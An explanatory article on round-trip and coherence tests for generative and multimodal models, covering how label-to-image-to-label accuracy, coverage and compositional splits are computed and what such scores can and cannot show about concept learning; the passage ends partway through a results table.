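# Round-trip tests of concept learning: generating an image from a label and classifying it back

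## The test and the argument behind it

A round-trip test checks whether a neural network has learned a concept such as "seven", "zebra" or "red bird". The tester has the network generate pictures from a name, then sees whether an observer who has only the pictures gives the same name. The method applies to multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data. Researchers have used it since at least 2017 as evidence that a model has understood a concept.

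In a simple run, the generator produces 100 images for each of the ten digit names from "zero" to "nine", 1,000 in all. A classifier, which is a separate network trained beforehand on real handwritten digits and independently of the generator, then labels the images without seeing the names. If it classifies 93 of the 100 images generated for "seven" as sevens, the score for seven is 93%. The generator's score is the mean of the ten digit scores.

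In *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) ran this test on their own model, using a classifier that labels 99.4% of real test digits correctly. When the model generated images in the standard way, the classifier found the requested digit in 16% of them, compared with the 10% expected from blind guessing. That rose to 97% when the researchers changed how the model samples one part of its internal code, without retraining it. Most of the failures were legible images of the wrong digit, and a handful of digits kept appearing whatever the request.

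### Terms and formula

A modality is a kind of data, such as image, text, sound or a list of attributes. *Discriminative Multimodal Learning via Conditional Priors in Generative Models* (2021) describes a digit dataset with three modalities: a handwritten digit, a street-view photograph of a house number, and an eight-character string that is blank except for the digit's name. The label is the name the test starts from.

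The generator, written G, turns a label into images. It usually works through a latent representation, an internal vector of numbers. The label picks out a region in the space of possible vectors, the model draws a point from that region at random, and a decoder turns the point into pixels. Because of the random draw, the same label gives a different image each time. The judge classifier, written C, is the separately trained network that labels the results. Round-trip accuracy is then

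accuracy = the average, over labels y and images x drawn from G(x | y), of 1[C(x) = y]

where the bracketed term, the indicator, equals 1 if the judge's label matches the request and 0 if it doesn't.

With K equally frequent labels, the chance level is 1/K. Suppose a generator is asked for each of the ten digits 100 times and draws an eight every time. It is right for the 100 requests for an eight and wrong for the other 900, so it scores 10%. Any other mixture of images gives the same expected score, as long as it doesn't depend on the request. When labels are not equally frequent, the score can differ from 1/K. If half of all requests were for eights, for example, the same generator would score 50%. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) tests generated CT and MRI scans of nine kinds and averages the nine per-class scores, which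 keeps chance at 1/9 however many scans each class has.

The same work also runs the judge on real scans it has not seen before, as an upper reference. This is good practice because a score of 90% on generated images nearly matches the reference if the judge gets 91% of real images right, but falls well short if it gets 99%. A generator could still score above the reference by producing only textbook examples, which are easier to label than real ones.

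### Forms of the test

The run with the ten digits is an external check, in which the model under test generates the images and an outside judge labels them. This is the most common form of the test, and it also has practical uses. In *Enriching Earth Observation labeled data with Quantum Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Mauro, De Falco and colleagues (2025) wanted synthetic satellite images as training data, so they needed a protocol to verify that each image showed the intended type of land cover. Recent image generators rarely fail the external check on everyday categories. *GenSyn10* (2026) reports on 60,000 images from three generators, spread evenly over the ten classes of a standard photograph collection. The best classifier trained on the real photographs gave 96.86% of the generated images the intended label.

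In a self-check, the model under test interprets its own output. This became possible on a large scale with unified multimodal models, which can both interpret and generate images. *UniCorn* (2026) introduces UniCycle, a benchmark with 1,401 test items. For each item, the model generates an image from a written instruction and then answers questions about the image, which may be multiple-choice, yes-or-no or open-ended. The score measures how much of the instruction the model can recover from its own image.

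A related test starts from a real image, turns it into words, and turns the words back into an image. In Unified-Bench, from *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025), a model describes each of 100 source images and then regenerates the image from its own description. According to *UniPath* (2026), the scoring uses four networks that turn images into vectors to measure how similar the new image is to the original. There is no label to recover, so there is no chance level of 1/K. The score also depends on how much detail the description includes, so a model that has learned the concept "dog" perfectly will still lose points if it leaves out the colour of the sofa.

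Recognition and reconstruction tests resemble the round trip, but neither goes from a label to an image and back. In a recognition test, the model labels a real photograph, which an ordinary classifier can do without being able to generate anything. In a reconstruction test, the model compresses an image into its latent representation and decodes it again, so the latent vector comes from the very image the model has to reproduce. Bach and colleagues show that the model that drew the requested digit 16% of the time reconstructed real digits almost perfectly, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that a model can generate the right image from a label.

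### Where the reasoning comes from

Vedantam, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination*, link these scores to understanding through the example of a purple hippo. People can easily picture one although none exists, and asking someone for a few sketches is a way to check whether they understand the phrase. The researchers say they took the idea from education, where teachers have to find out what a student has grasped. In their test, a model generates several images from a description, and a classifier judges them in place of a human observer. They trained the classifier in advance and used the same one for every model. They scored the images for correctness, coverage and the handling of new combinations of attributes. Round-trip accuracy is the simplest case of correctness, with a single attribute in the description.

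Vedantam and colleagues preferred to evaluate "externally observable data", here the generated images, rather than the latent space, because this allowed an objective comparison of methods through properties that are easy to measure. Other researchers at the time judged a latent space by its "disentanglement", roughly whether separate directions in the space correspond to separate factors such as size or position. Checking this requires knowing the true factors, which is easy for images from a graphics program with recorded settings and hard for almost anything else. The preference for observable data seems reasonable, because anyone can put two models' images side by side, even when their latent spaces differ in size and layout and there is no obvious way to compare them.

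The choice has a drawback, which one of their own experiments illustrates. They trained a model on digit images without labels and gave it a latent space of only two dimensions so that they could map it. They then coloured the map by whether each digit was odd or even and small or large. The generated digits looked good, but the region for large even digits was almost missing from the map. So a model can generate good images even when its latent space is not organised by the concepts that interest the tester, and an evaluation based only on the images may not reveal this.

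In the conference version of the work, under the same title, Vedantam, Fischer and colleagues (2018) recast the classroom as a game for two. A speaker thinks of a concept, for instance men with black hair, and sends a description to a listener. The listener forms an internal representation of what the description means and draws a set of pictures from it. The speaker then checks the pictures against the original concept. Their model has a counterpart for each step. It assumes that an image x and a description y both arise from a shared latent vector z:

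p(x, y, z) = p(z) p(x | z) p(y | z)

Here p(z) is the prior distribution over latent vectors, and the other two terms are decoders, one for images and one for descriptions. Two other networks, the encoders, estimate z from an image alone or from a description alone. The model draws by encoding a description into z and decoding z into an image, and it names a picture by encoding the image into z and decoding z into a description. Because both tasks use the same latent space, it was natural to hope that a test of drawing would provide some evidence about comprehension in general.

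They also argue that generating is harder to fake than recognising. Earlier work on new combinations of attributes had used no generative models, and they write that generation is arguably "a much more stringent test of whether a model has truly understood". A network can tell zebras from horses by the stripes alone, but to draw a zebra it must also produce the legs, head and posture. However, the test is only as stringent as the classifier that judges the image, because a classifier that also relies on stripes will accept a striped blob.

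### The inference in numbered premises

A teacher who asks for a drawing takes a good deal for granted. She knows a hippo when she sees one, she assumes that a child who can draw one hippo could draw others, she can see that the child isn't tracing, and she has no doubt that the child who drew the hippo is the one who will point to it at the zoo. With a model, each of these turns into a premise that needs its own support:

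1. The judge's label reports what the image shows.
2. The recognised images represent the concept's full range and its new combinations with other attributes.
3. Reliable generation requires an internal representation of the concept, and neither stored examples nor a superficial cue would be enough.
4. The ability that generates is the same ability that recognises and reasons.

If all four hold, a model with high round-trip accuracy has learned the concept. If only some hold, the score still supports a weaker conclusion.

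By itself, the score shows only that the judge's outputs match the generator's inputs. A judge with ten possible labels assigns one of them even to an image of static. Concluding that an image shows a seven because the judge labels it "seven" therefore requires the premise about the judge's label.

The premise about range is necessary because the formula doesn't measure variety. A generator that stored one good picture of each digit and returned it 100 times would score 100%. The premise about internal representation is also necessary, because such a generator is a lookup table of ten pictures and contains nothing that one would want to call the concept of seven. Models built like that of Vedantam and colleagues generate every image from a latent vector, but this doesn't establish that the vector represents the concept rather than something that merely correlates with it in the training data.

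A network can recognise a concept well and still draw it badly, even though drawing and recognising may seem like one ability in people who can draw. In Bach and colleagues' model, the code meant to carry digit identity sorted real digits into the right groups with 99.15% accuracy. Yet when the same model generated digits in the standard way, it failed to produce the requested digit five times out of six.

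That example also shows that a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. The score rose from 16% to 97% without further learning, so the model already had what it needed to draw the right digit, but the standard way of generating didn't use it.

In a self-check, the model classifies its own images instead of leaving this to an outside judge. The test must then also assume that the generator and the classifier don't share a private code, meaning a feature of the image that reveals the label only to this model. When Bach and colleagues moved from digits to small photographs, the model's own classifier recognised the requested class in 68.1% of the generated images, while the independent judge recognised it in 41%. Shared mistakes are a milder version of the same problem. *Unison* (2026) describes a model that is shown a picture of five people, counts six, and then draws six.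 The benchmark scores such cases zero because the count and the drawing agree but are both wrong.

The word "concept" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It can mean just a class label, as in the run with the ten digits. Vedantam and colleagues use it to mean a set of attribute values, such as "big" and "red", that determines what all examples must have in common and which things count as examples. By this definition, "bird" is a more abstract concept than "big bird", and a model that has learned "bird" should draw both small and large birds.

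"Understanding" is harder to define. On a behavioural reading, understanding a concept means being able to do certain things with it on request, such as draw it, pick it out, or combine it with others. On a representational reading, it means having an internal state that stands for the concept and makes all those abilities possible. The 2017 paper uses both readings. It defines visual imagination as the creation of a latent representation, an internal event, but measures it entirely by output. Someone who holds the behavioural view can drop the premise about internal representation, but then has to test recognition and reasoning directly or show that they go together with drawing. The representational view needs that premise, and it is the one for which finished pictures provide the least evidence.

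## Correctness, coverage and new combinations of attributes

Vedantam and colleagues wanted scores that would fall if a model could draw only one kind of 7, or only the kinds in its training data. In logic, a concept's intension is the set of properties that define it, and its extension is the set of things it covers. Correctness measures whether the images fit the intension, and coverage measures whether they spread across the extension. Compositionality measures whether the images still fit the intension when the model hasn't seen that combination of attributes before.

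### The three measures

Each request specifies a set O of attributes and leaves a set M open, so "red bird" specifies the colour and leaves the size open. For every generated image x, the judge classifier predicts a value ŷₖ(x) for each attribute k. Correctness is the share of requested values yₖ that it finds:

correctness = average over images x of (1/|O|) Σ_{k in O} 1[ŷₖ(x) = yₖ]

Coverage concerns the open attributes. For each of them, it compares the true distribution of values within the concept, pₖ, with the distribution that the judge finds in the generated images, qₖ:

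coverage = (1/|M|) Σ_{k in M} (1 − JS(pₖ, qₖ))

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With m as the midpoint (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Vedantam and colleagues chose to compare against the true distribution rather than simply reward variety because attributes can go together. If most big birds are red, a faithful set of big birds should be mostly red too.

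Coverage is a lenient measure. Suppose half of all red birds are big, and a model draws only small ones. The divergence is 0.31, so the model scores 69% although it misses half of what the label covers. Missing a rare variant barely lowers the score. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels, about 6.5% of the training faces wear glasses, so a model that never draws glasses would still score about 97% on that attribute. When Vedantam and colleagues did not specify whether faces should have glasses, nearly all the generated faces had none.

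The formula also treats each attribute separately. If birds are evenly split by size and colour, a model that draws only big red birds and small white birds gets full coverage for "bird" without drawing a big white one. Coverage counts only labelled attributes, so drawing every seven in the same handwriting doesn't lower it.

Compositionality is measured by applying the correctness formula to a compositional split, where the test combinations never occur in training but their individual attribute values do. For example, a model might train on big red birds and small white birds, then have to draw big white birds and small red ones. Descriptions that leave out an attribute, such as "big bird", were also new to the models in this experiment, which trained only on complete descriptions.

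### The experiment with digits

For the main experiment, Vedantam and colleagues placed handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection on a larger canvas and varied their location, orientation and size. They made ten versions of each of the 70,000 original images. They treat each of the 240 complete descriptions (10 digits × 4 locations × 3 orientations × 2 sizes) as a concept. The compositional split puts 204 concepts in the training set, 12 in a validation set for tuning, and 24 in the test set.

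They compared three ways of training the same kind of model: their own objective, TELBO; JMVAE, from Suzuki and colleagues (2017); and BiVCCA, from Wang and colleagues (2016). In each case, the model turns a description into a region of latent space by multiplying one bell-shaped distribution for each specified attribute with the prior:

q(z | y_O) ∝ p(z) Π_{k in O} q(z | yₖ)

Every further attribute narrows the region. A vague request leaves it wide, so the images should vary more. The published scores, in per cent, are:

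| Training objective | Correctness, seen concepts | Correctness, one attribute open | Coverage, one attribute open | Correctness, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMVAE | 85.15 | 82.00 | 88.52 | 76.86 |
| TELBO | 82.08 | 81.63 | 91.14 | 75.61 |
| BiVCCA | 67.38 | 70.68 | 85.28 | 68.58 |

BiVCCA does worst because its objective requires any point in a description's region to be good at producing every training image with that description, and the best compromise is a blurry average of those images. JMVAE fits the region to where the concept's training images lie, so the decoder mostly receives points similar to those it was trained on. TELBO pulls the region towards the broad prior, which adds variety but sometimes yields points that the decoder never learned to handle. This would explain why JMVAE leads on correctness for complete descriptions and TELBO leads on coverage.

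The ranking is fragile, though. In the July 2017 version of the paper, TELBO scored highest on seen concepts with 90.76%, against 86.38% for JMVAE and 80.57% for BiVCCA. On unseen combinations, they scored 83.10%, 79.34% and 75.18% respectively. TELBO's correctness fell to 77.79% when one attribute was left unspecified, but the published version shows almost no such drop. Part of the earlier drop arose because Vedantam and colleagues then used a less restricted encoder for complete descriptions.

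A single training setting can matter more than the choice of objective. TELBO's published score of 82.08% depends on giving the attributes 50 times their normal weight relative to the image, and with normal weight it falls to 60.47%. The published error margins are mostly below two percentage points, but they come from five parts of the test set and don't show how much retraining the models would change the scores.

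Shorter training may also explain some of JMVAE's eight-point drop on unseen combinations, since Vedantam and colleagues trained the models for 250,000 steps in the main experiment but 160,000 on the compositional split. BiVCCA's score rose by about a point, but this doesn't show that it combines attributes well. It already generated poor images of seen concepts, so its score had less room to fall on unseen ones.

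The conference version also tests the opposite direction, from extension to intension. The model receives five images and must pick the description that fits the whole set. If the images show sevens in two different corners, the answer should be "seven", not "seven, top left". JMVAE chose correctly in 54.66% of cases, TELBO in 35.66% and BiVCCA in 28.00%, compared with 0.28% for random choice.

### What the average hides

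The correctness of 76.86% is an average over four attributes, some of which are easy to guess, so it does not show that the model usually draws everything the request describes. Random guessing gets the digit right one time in ten, the location one time in four, the orientation one time in three and the size one time in two. Its average correctness is therefore 29.6%, even though it gets all four right only once in 240 attempts.

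The average also doesn't determine how many images are entirely right. If correctness is c, an image contains 4(1 − c) mistakes on average. If every faulty image has just one mistake, the share of faulty images is also 4(1 − c), which leaves 4c − 3 entirely right. If every faulty image is wrong on all four attributes, the share that is entirely right is c. So for JMVAE, between 41% and 85% of images could be entirely right on seen concepts, where its correctness is 85.15%, and between 7% and 77% on unseen combinations, where it is 76.86%. If mistakes were equally frequent and independent across the four attributes, the share for unseen combinations would be about 35%.

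The mean can also hide a complete failure on one attribute. A model that always gets the location, orientation and size right but picks the digit at random would have a correctness of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1)/4, or 77.5%, slightly more than the best published score on unseen combinations. Few people would say that such a model had learned "small upright seven, top left". This calculation assumes a perfect judge, but the actual one averages about 93.5% on real images, so the model would score a few points less, probably below JMVAE. Even so, JMVAE's lead over this model would be far smaller than its 47-point lead over blind guessing.

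The obvious remedy is to count an image as correct only if all the requested attributes are right, and also to report a score for each attribute. The joint score suits a concept test because a big seven is not a partial success when the label asks for a small seven. The separate scores help identify which attribute causes the failures.

### Why unseen combinations are stronger evidence

A lookup table of stored pictures has nothing to retrieve for a new combination. A model that can draw a small white bird after training on big white birds and small red ones can change the size without changing the colour, which suggests that it handles the two separately. Success gives some support to the premise about internal representation.

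Experiments confirm that the two kinds of test come apart. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, on simple synthetic pictures. They varied how many of the possible combinations of two attributes occurred in training, while making sure that each single value appeared at least once. Instead of a trained judge, they used fixed measurement rules, such as counting separate patches of colour. On combinations from the training set, average accuracy was at least 99.3% for every pair of attributes. The table gives the accuracy on unseen combinations, in per cent, for one attribute of each pair:

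| Pair (attribute scored) | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and rotation (rotation) | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Position and shape (shape) | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and size (size) | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Colour and count (count) | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Shape and count (shape) | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

All these models would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only familiar combinations. The results in the last row may be less reliable, because many of those images contain touching objects that the measurement rules merge into one.

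With the number of training images fixed, training on more combinations helped, while adding images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. In the experiments with colour and shape, accuracy on new pairs was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and 100% when it had appeared in six or more. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) finds a similar dependence in scenes with several objects, where accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more combinations were left out of training, most of all for spatial relations. It also points out that earlier successes with single objects came from training data that covered an unrealistically large share of the possible combinations.

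A compositional score means little unless it is reported with the share of combinations in the training set. Vedantam and colleagues kept 85% of their combinations for training. The benchmark in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) has 120 of 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour in training, and 51 of 74 combinations of face attributes. These tests are not equally hard, so their scores are not directly comparable.

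### Near neighbours and linked attributes

A new combination may differ from a training combination in only one attribute. In the digit experiment, each concept has 15 such neighbours: nine with another digit, three with another location, two with another orientation and one with another size. Since 204 of the 240 concepts are in training, a test concept will almost always have several neighbours there. A lookup table could return a stored image of one of them and get three of the four attributes right. With a perfect judge, its correctness would be 75%, close to the published scores of 75.61% and 76.86%. It would score somewhat less with the actual judge, but this is still a much higher baseline than blind guessing. Under joint scoring, the lookup table would score almost zero because one attribute would still be wrong.

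Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used both distance and joint scoring in their test. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 synthetic images that varied in shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small), which gives eight possible concepts. The training set included four: large red circles and the three concepts that differ from them in one attribute. Of the other four, three differ from the nearest training concept in one attribute, and small blue triangles differ in two.

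They judged the images with three linear probes, small classifiers that each predict one attribute. A model's accuracy on a concept is the product of the probabilities that the probes assign to the three requested values. If each probe assigns 80%, the mean is 80% but the product is 51%. Chance level is 12.5%. The product can't be high when the model fails on one attribute, but it only approximates the share of entirely correct images, because a probe's low confidence reduces it even for a correct image.

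The model learned the concepts in order of distance. By the 4th pass through the training data, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but almost everything stayed red, the majority colour, until about the 10th. Blue appeared in the concepts one change away around the 20th pass and in small blue triangles around the 40th. The model eventually drew all the unseen combinations correctly. Progress on small blue triangles looked smooth when measured by the mean accuracy of the three attributes, but sudden when measured by the product, because colour was the last attribute the model got right.

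Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple calculation. If a model learns each of n attributes independently, with probability p per step, it has learned all of them after t steps with probability

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

For three attributes and p = 0.1, the chance of having learned any one of them is 65% after 10 steps, but the chance of having learned all three is only 28%. After 30 steps, the figures are 96% and 88%. The curve for the combination stays low for longer and then rises more steeply, even though no single attribute is learned suddenly. A low score early in training may therefore look like a failure to combine attributes when the model hasn't finished learning one of them.

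Attributes that are linked in the training data cause a different problem. In one experiment, only one of the four training concepts, small blue triangles, had the code for "small". When the researchers requested small circles, red or blue, the model drew small triangles. Such an image would still score two out of three when averaged over attributes. Additional training on a missing combination didn't fix this, and in some cases the new examples overwrote what the model had learned.

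The model may have learned properly from its data here. Every small shape it had seen was a triangle, so the data were consistent with "small" meaning "small triangle". A person, who already knows what size is, would probably guess otherwise. A low score on such a split is weak evidence about the model's general ability to learn attributes, but good evidence that this model lacks the concept "small" as people use it. A high score would be impressive, because the training data alone would not have forced the model to separate size from shape.

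"Bald woman" is a natural example of linked attributes. In the CelebA training set, nine images are labelled as bald women, and Vedantam and colleagues found that all nine were mislabelled. Both TELBO and JMVAE could still sometimes produce a reasonable picture of a bald woman, but the researchers say they selected the examples they show, and they give no success rate. Okawa and colleagues also used CelebA, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. The model again learned combinations roughly in order of distance, but it learned one unseen combination before the training ones, apparently because women are more common in the data.

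Even when the same combinations are missing from training, success depends on how a model generates images. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, compared MaskGIT, which builds images by choosing entries from a fixed codebook, with models that predict continuous values. They counted an image as correct only if the probes' top choice matched the request for every attribute. The continuous models did consistently better on combinations two changes away from those in training. Of the design changes tested, replacing MaskGIT's codebook choices with continuous predictions improved results most.

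When Farid and colleagues randomly removed each attribute from the training descriptions 10% of the time, the models also typically failed on at least some new combinations, even when every attribute was specified in the test. Captions for ordinary photographs leave out far more, so a model trained on them may combine attributes poorly even if its training data includes all the relevant ones.

A compositional split also doesn't test values that are missing from the training set, because it only combines familiar values in new ways. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. Accuracy was 96.8% for new sizes within that range but 51.5% for the sizes tested outside it. When the training images contained two to seven circles, the models averaged 52.5% on requests for zero, one, eight or nine. One model did well on one, eight and nine but drew up to three circles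 when the request was for none. An unfamiliar value for one attribute could also cause errors in another. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together, an unfamiliar position cut accuracy on shape from 100% to 32%, although all the requested shapes had been in the training set.

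## Coherence between modalities in models that fill in a missing one

The models of Vedantam and colleagues linked two modalities, an image and a list of attributes. Later models link three or more and can generate whichever one is missing. For example, such a model can generate a picture from the word "seven" or the word from a picture. Researchers score the results by coherence, which is how far the modalities agree on the content they share. When the input is a name and the output is an image, coherence is the same as round-trip accuracy measured with a classifier outside the model.

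### How the models work

Most of these models are multimodal variational autoencoders, like that of Vedantam and colleagues. They have one encoder and one decoder per modality, which all share a latent space. Each encoder turns its input into a bell-shaped distribution over latent vectors. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the input and penalises distributions that differ from the prior, with the penalty weighted by a setting called β.

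With M modalities, x₁ to x_M, the earlier formula for an image and a description simply gets one decoder term per modality.

To fill in a missing modality, the model encodes the ones that are present, draws a latent vector z, and runs the missing modality's decoder on z.

A model that fills in a missing modality needs a rule for combining encoders when several modalities are present. With M modalities, a separate encoder for every combination would take 2^M − 1 networks, which is 7 for three modalities and 31 for five. Newer models therefore train only M encoders, one for each modality, and combine the distributions they produce.

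MVAE (Wu and Goodman, 2018) multiplies the encoders' distributions, so narrow ones count for more than wide ones. *Aggregation of Dependent Expert Distributions in Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Mancisidor, Jenssen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single latent coordinate. One encoder's distribution has a mean of 4 and a variance of 3, and another's has a mean of 8 and a variance of 1. Their product has a mean of 7, closer to the more precise estimate. However, an encoder with too narrow a distribution can override the others even when it is wrong.

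Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models*, proposed MMVAE, which averages the distributions instead. In training, it encodes one modality at a time and reconstructs all of them from the result. MoPoE-VAE (Sutter and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the distributions within each subset of modalities, then averages across the subsets.

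The choice of rule affects what a coherence score means. MMVAE and MoPoE-VAE train on the same task the test measures, because they have to reconstruct the image from a latent vector that comes from the text alone. MVAE never trains on generating one modality from another, so a lower score may partly reflect that lack of training rather than a failure to learn what a seven is.

### Cross, joint and leave-one-out coherence

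Each modality b has its own judge classifier, C_b, which researchers train on real data of that kind. Write x̂_b for the generated item and y for the true label. Cross coherence measures generation from one modality a to another:

cross coherence (a → b) = average over test items of 1[C_b(x̂_b) = y], with x̂_b generated from x_a

Leave-one-out coherence uses the same formula but gives the model every modality except b. With five modalities, the model receives four and generates the fifth.

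Joint coherence has no input at all. The model draws z from the prior, decodes it into every modality, and the judges check whether the results match each other:

joint coherence = average over draws of z of 1[C₁(x̂₁) = C₂(x̂₂) = … = C_M(x̂_M)]

If the outputs were unrelated and all ten digits equally frequent, two modalities would agree 10% of the time and three would agree 1%. But a model that always produced an eight in every modality would score 100%. Joint coherence is therefore hard to interpret without a count of how often each digit appears.

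Each example in MNIST-SVHN-Text is a triple of a handwritten digit, a house number (from a collection called SVHN) and an eight-character string. The version that Mancisidor and colleagues use has 200,000 triples for testing. To test the digit seven, the model starts with a string that contains "seven" and three blanks. The text encoder turns the string into 20 means and 20 variances, one pair for each latent dimension, and the model draws a vector z of 20 numbers from this distribution. The MNIST decoder turns z into the 784 pixel values of a 28 by 28 image, which the MNIST judge then labels. The cross coherence from text to MNIST for this digit is the share of "seven" strings whose images are labelled "7". Decoding the same vectors with the SVHN decoder and labelling the results with the SVHN judge gives the score from text to house numbers.

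Mancisidor and colleagues report an average they call conditional coherence, taken over every combination of inputs that leaves out the target. For MNIST digits, the model generates the image from text, from a photograph of a house number, and from both. If the three scores were 90%, 50% and 91%, the average would be 77%, which would hide that the model gets the digit wrong half the time when it has only the photograph.

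The average also includes the reverse direction. Given a handwritten seven, the text decoder produces a character for each of the eight positions, and a text classifier assigns the string to a digit. This is essentially a recognition test, so a model that names digits well but draws them badly could still have a fairly high conditional coherence. Only the scores for generated images bear on whether generating an image shows understanding, so it would be better to report them separately.

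Generated words are easier to check than generated pictures, because a word can be compared with its correct spelling and no such exact comparison exists for a drawing of a seven. Mancisidor and colleagues' own model produced strings including "ziro", "hrhree" and "fire" from random latent vectors. The text classifier may well count "ziro" as a correct zero, but comparing the strings with the ten correct spellings would reject all three.

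### The first coherence scores and a later attempt to repeat them

Shi and colleagues connect coherence to understanding through the example of a bird. In their view, a thorough understanding of what a bird is includes how its appearance relates to its description, and one demonstrates it by picturing birds, telling them from other things and describing them. They set four criteria for a successful multimodal model:

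- The latent space separates what the modalities share from what is specific to each.
- Modalities generated together match.
- A modality generated from another preserves the content they have in common.
- Learning from several modalities improves the generation of each one.

Joint and cross coherence measure the two criteria about matching content. Shi and colleagues paired each MNIST digit with 20 random SVHN house numbers of the same class, so the two images in a pair had only their class in common. The researchers compared MMVAE with MVAE, measured coherence with existing digit classifiers, and averaged the results over five training runs.

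Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2023), in *Multi-Modal Latent Diffusion*, later tested both models on the same kind of data. They rebuilt the models in their own code, gave all of them the same encoder and decoder architecture, and used the settings that each model's authors recommended. They also tested their own model, MLD. The table gives coherence in per cent, with chance at about 10%:

| Model | Tested by | Joint | MNIST to SVHN | SVHN to MNIST |
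|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVAE | Shi and colleagues | 42.1 | 86.4 | 69.1 |
| MVAE | Shi and colleagues | 12.7 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| MMVAE | Bounoua and colleagues | 37.8 | 11.7 | 67.6 |
| MVAE | Bounoua and colleagues | 38.2 | 48.2 | 28.6 |
| MLD | Bounoua and colleagues | 85.2 | 83.8 | 79.1 |

In the original experiment, MMVAE led by a wide margin on every score and MVAE was at chance. In the repetition, MMVAE's score for generating house numbers fell from 86.4% to 11.7%, below MVAE's, while its other scores hardly changed. The drop is therefore specific to generating house numbers under the new conditions, and is little evidence about whether combining encoders by averaging lets a model learn digits. The scores in this experiment are also sensitive to configuration. MMVAE+, a later version of MMVAE, scored 13.2% from MNIST to SVHN in one configuration and 55.3% in another, which differed in a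 setting labelled K = 10, apparently the number of latent samples per training example.

A coherence score near chance is therefore poor evidence that a type of model can't learn a concept. It doesn't even show that the model tested lacks the concept, as with Bach and colleagues' digit model. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a probe could read the digit from MVAE's encoding of an MNIST image with 95.7% accuracy.

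### Coherence against image quality

Daunhawer, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limitations of Multimodal VAEs*, trained more than 400 models to find out why multimodal autoencoders generate worse images than autoencoders with a single modality. They mainly used PolyMNIST, in which each item consists of five images of the same digit in different handwriting on five different kinds of background. They measured leave-one-out coherence, and they measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID uses a standard image network to turn generated and real images into vectors, then compares the overall statistics of the two sets. Lower values are better.

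MMVAE and MoPoE-VAE had better coherence than MVAE but produced much worse images. Even at their best settings of β, their FID was more than 60 points worse than that of the single-modality models. MVAE matched the single-modality models on image quality, and its coherence improved considerably at higher values of β, which earlier comparisons had not shown.

A theorem in the same paper accounts for the poor image quality. When a model trains by reconstructing all modalities from only some of them, it can't recover information that is specific to the absent ones. This puts a fixed limit on how closely its training objective can approach the true distribution of the data, and no improvement to the encoders or decoders removes it. The size of the shortfall is

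Δ = Σ_A ω_A H(X_rest | X_A)

Here A is a subset of modalities, ω_A is how often training encodes that subset, and H(X_rest | X_A) is the information in the remaining modalities that can't be inferred from A. Suppose a model learns from digit images and digit names and encodes each alone half the time. The image determines the name, so encoding only the image loses nothing. Encoding only the name loses the details of the handwriting. If those take 600 bits on average to specify, the shortfall is half of that, 300 bits per pair. The shortfall disappears if training always encodes all the modalities together, as in the version of MVAE that Daunhawer and colleagues used in their main comparison.

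A digit classifier does not use the lost information, so a model can have perfect coherence however large the shortfall. Daunhawer and colleagues did notice that the images MMVAE and MoPoE-VAE generated from another modality varied little in handwriting or background.

They also point out that, with unlimited training data, a model could reach perfect coherence by memorising which examples go together. The digit tests don't guard against this as well as a compositional split would, because although the test images are new, each shows one of ten digits that the model has seen thousands of times in every modality.

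### What happened when the digits moved

To make the test harder, Daunhawer and colleagues shrank each PolyMNIST digit to half its height and width and put it at a random position on the background. The five images of each item still shared only the digit. Coherence fell sharply for all three models at every setting of β, and most of the images generated from other modalities contained no digit.

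The judges classified 93.5% to 96.9% of real shrunken digits correctly, so their errors don't explain the low coherence. The networks were also large enough to draw such digits, because digits appeared in most images when a model encoded and decoded the same image. With MMVAE, coherence stayed at chance even in a version with only two modalities and the original code.

The likely cause is that the other images no longer show where the digit should go. The training objective compares the generated image with one target, pixel by pixel, so the decoder learns a compromise between all possible targets. In these experiments, the best guess for a pixel was roughly its median value. If a small digit could be anywhere, each pixel belongs to the background more often than to a stroke, so the best guess is an empty background. With full-size digits in a fixed position, the strokes of different sevens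 overlap, so the compromise still looks like a seven.

The theorem can't fully explain the failure, because it puts no such limit on MVAE, which also failed. The result also casts doubt on the earlier high scores. A child who can draw a seven in the middle of the page can draw a smaller one in the corner without learning a new concept. These models drew digits successfully only when the digits were always in the same place, which suggests that they had learned typical pixel patterns for each digit in that position rather than anything as general as "seven".

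### Newer models

In 2025, Mancisidor and colleagues introduced CoDE-VAE. It resembles MVAE but allows for the fact that the encoders' errors may be correlated, since all the modalities describe the same object. It also trains on every subset of modalities and learns how much weight to give each one. On MNIST-SVHN-Text, the results were as follows, with coherence in per cent:

| Model | Conditional coherence | Joint coherence | FID of images generated from other modalities |
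|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 38 | 18 | 41.1 |
| MVTCAE | 66 | 15 | 38.3 |
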